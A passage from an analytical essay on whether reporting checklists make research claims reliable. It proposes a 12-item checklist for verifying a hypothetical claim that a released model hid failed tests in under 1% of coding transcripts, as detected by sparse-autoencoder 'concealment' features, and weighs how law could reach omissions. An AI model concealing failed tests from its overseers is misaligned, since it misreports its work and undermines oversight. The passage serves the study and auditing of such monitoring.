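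A more complete report can still be inaccurate. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) compared the CONSORT checklists from 12 randomly chosen trials with the published papers. Six of the trials needed a special version of the checklist, but none used it. Of the other six, only one paper matched its checklist on all six items examined. One team claimed to have described its allocation concealment, but wrote in the paper only that someone had picked a card blindly.

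With a sample of 12, the true share of trials with the right checklist and no mismatch could be from under 1% to about 38%. Some mismatches were also minor, such as information that appeared in a different part of the paper. But all 12 papers appeared in journals that required the checklist and published it. Blanco and colleagues suspect that a completed form falsely reassures editors and reviewers.

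NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, made a reproducibility checklist compulsory in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that when the conference asked whether the answers had been useful for evaluating a submission, 34% of respondents said yes. Many "yes" answers on the checklist were associated with a higher acceptance rate. Better papers may have more to report, but authors who know about the pattern have a reason to tick "yes".

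*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) describes a checklist for research on language processing. Authors had to state whether their papers included each item, but they did not have to include any of them. The conferences did not publish the answers, and some authors gave the same answer to every question.

Publishing checklist answers has not made them reliable. The language-processing conference EMNLP released the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025, and authors apparently knew that it would. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 1,809 checklists from the main track. Authors had to explain 2,074 of their "no" answers, and about 45% of the explanations were blank or no longer than ten words. A short explanation can be adequate, so that figure overstates how many were inadequate. The contradictions in 281 of the checklists (15.5% according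 to the paper's main text, though its abstract gives 6%) are harder to excuse, such as denying the use of any datasets or other research materials and then claiming to have documented them.

Software may help with checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reports a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which authors submitted 234 papers to a language model that reviewed their checklists. Most of the authors' answers were "yes", but the model recommended improving between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers for every paper. The model may have been too strict, so its advice does not measure how many answers were wrong.

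REFORMS, a consensus checklist for science that uses machine learning, came out in 2024 and lacks CONSORT's decades of evidence. Judging by older checklists, a developer would probably report more if it had to complete one, but a reviewer should not assume that the completed checklist is accurate.

### A draft checklist for one claim

Jinnath and Zhao suggest a minimum word count for explanations, but authors can easily pad them. A number or a file is harder to fudge and easier to check. The draft below applies this idea to an invented claim that a released model concealed a failed test in fewer than 1% of 5,000 coding transcripts. The evidence for the claim is that the model's "concealment" features rose above the activation threshold in only 30 of the transcripts.

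| Item | What the developer supplies | How a reviewer can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | The plan, its hash and the date the hash became public | From outside |
| 2. Model version | Hashes of the weights tested and the weights released | Internal access |
| 3. Logged work | The number of specifications tried, with the log | Internal access |
| 4. Unlogged work | The number of specifications tried outside the log | Trust |
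| 5. Adjacent layers | The number of transcripts flagged one layer earlier and one layer later | Internal access |
| 6. Dictionary | Its size, active features per token and share of variance explained | Internal access |
| 7. Second seed | Two dictionary files, and how many of the concealment features appear in both | From outside |
| 8. Threshold | A file with the features' highest activation in each transcript | From outside |
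| 9. Known cases | The number caught out of 200 transcripts with planted concealment | Internal access |
| 10. Baselines | The number of the same 200 caught by a model that only reads the text, and by a null model's features | Internal access |
| 11. Exclusions | The number of transcripts dropped, with a file giving the reason for each | Internal access |
| 12. Examples | A hashed list of the flagged transcripts, and the public random numbers that selected the ones shown | From outside |

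"From outside" means a reviewer needs only the published files. For example, the reviewer can compare the directions in the two dictionaries for item 7 and recount the flagged transcripts at any threshold for item 8. These checks show whether the files support the developer's numbers, but only someone with internal access can confirm that the files came from the model.

Suppose the developer reports for item 5 that it flagged 28 transcripts one layer earlier and 140 one layer later. The later layer's rate is 2.8%, almost three times the limit in the claim, so the reviewer would want to know why the developer chose the middle layer. Suppose it also reports for item 9 that the features caught 110 of the 200 planted cases, or 55%. If all 30 flagged transcripts are real cases, the likely total is 30/0.55, or about 55 transcripts. That is 1.1%, so the claim fails. If these items had only been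 yes-or-no questions about whether the developer had tested adjacent layers and known cases, the developer could have truthfully answered "yes" to both.

A reviewer would also learn something from a blank item. Items 5, 6 and 7 would be blank for Section 4.5 of Anthropic's April card. The developer should be free to write "not done", because training a second large SAE is expensive and some claims don't justify the cost.

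The draft would not have settled the dispute over the shuffling network, since no item tests whether an explanation is complete. It could also go out of date, because items 6 and 7 apply only to SAEs, which researchers may abandon. Lan and colleagues answer the same objection to their own guidelines by arguing that general approaches such as steering will last. Most of the draft's other items would still apply to a probe or an activation verbalizer.

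### Who could demand the answers

A medical journal can refuse a paper submitted without a checklist. Developers publish their own system cards, with no editor who can refuse them, so someone else has to demand a checklist.

An embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company with access to its systems, is in the best position to check the answers. They could verify all seven items that need internal access, and might notice unlogged work that nobody could find from the files. But the company decides what they can see and may be able to end the arrangement. After several months of working with the interpretability team, they may also come to share its view of which layer is the sensible choice. The evaluator's contract should therefore guarantee the right to publish the completed checklist, including any items left blank.

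External auditors have more independence but usually less access. Seth and Sankarapu name four groups that test models before release under voluntary agreements: the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. They judge that the agreements of 2024 and 2025 let such groups routinely examine only a model's behaviour. An auditor with only that access could check four of the 12 items, and only if the developer had published the files.

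The same paper compares the access that each AI law seems to assume with the access auditors actually have. California's SB-53, which covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, gets the worst of three ratings. An earlier bill with the same focus, SB-1047, would have required a third party to assess safety. SB-53 relies instead on disclosure and incident reports, so a developer can comply without letting anyone check its models' activations. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, on general-purpose models with systemic risk, gets the middle rating because controlled access to the developer's systems could close much of the gap. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements of what auditors can verify, not of what the law counts as compliance.

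The EU's AI Office is probably in the strongest position to get answers from developers. Besides asking for random samples of transcripts, it could use the Commission's power to request information and send a developer the 12 items as questions.

### Whether the law reaches omissions

A developer could leave out the unfavourable layer in three ways, and the law may treat each one differently. It could falsely write that it had tested only one layer. It could write that its monitoring flagged just 0.6% of transcripts without mentioning the 2.8% flagged at the next layer, which would be a half-truth. Or it could publish nothing about the experiment.

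California's SB-53, as signed in 2025, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. The false claim about layers would be covered if it was material to such a risk. The half-truth plausibly would be too, since a true statement can mislead by what it leaves out. Complete silence is harder to fit into a rule about statements. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a securities-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A court might reason similarly about SB-53, but the decision does not settle how it would read the statute.

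SB-53 also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely thought the middle layer was the right one could probably rely on this exemption. Most selective reporting is likely done in similar good faith, so the ban may do little to prevent it.

EU law goes further by covering omissions, but only in answers to a regulator's request. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for answering a formal request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". If the AI Office asked only for "relevant interpretability results", the developer could argue that the next layer was irrelevant. But if the Office asked for the number of transcripts flagged at each adjacent layer, an answer that left out the 140 would be incomplete.
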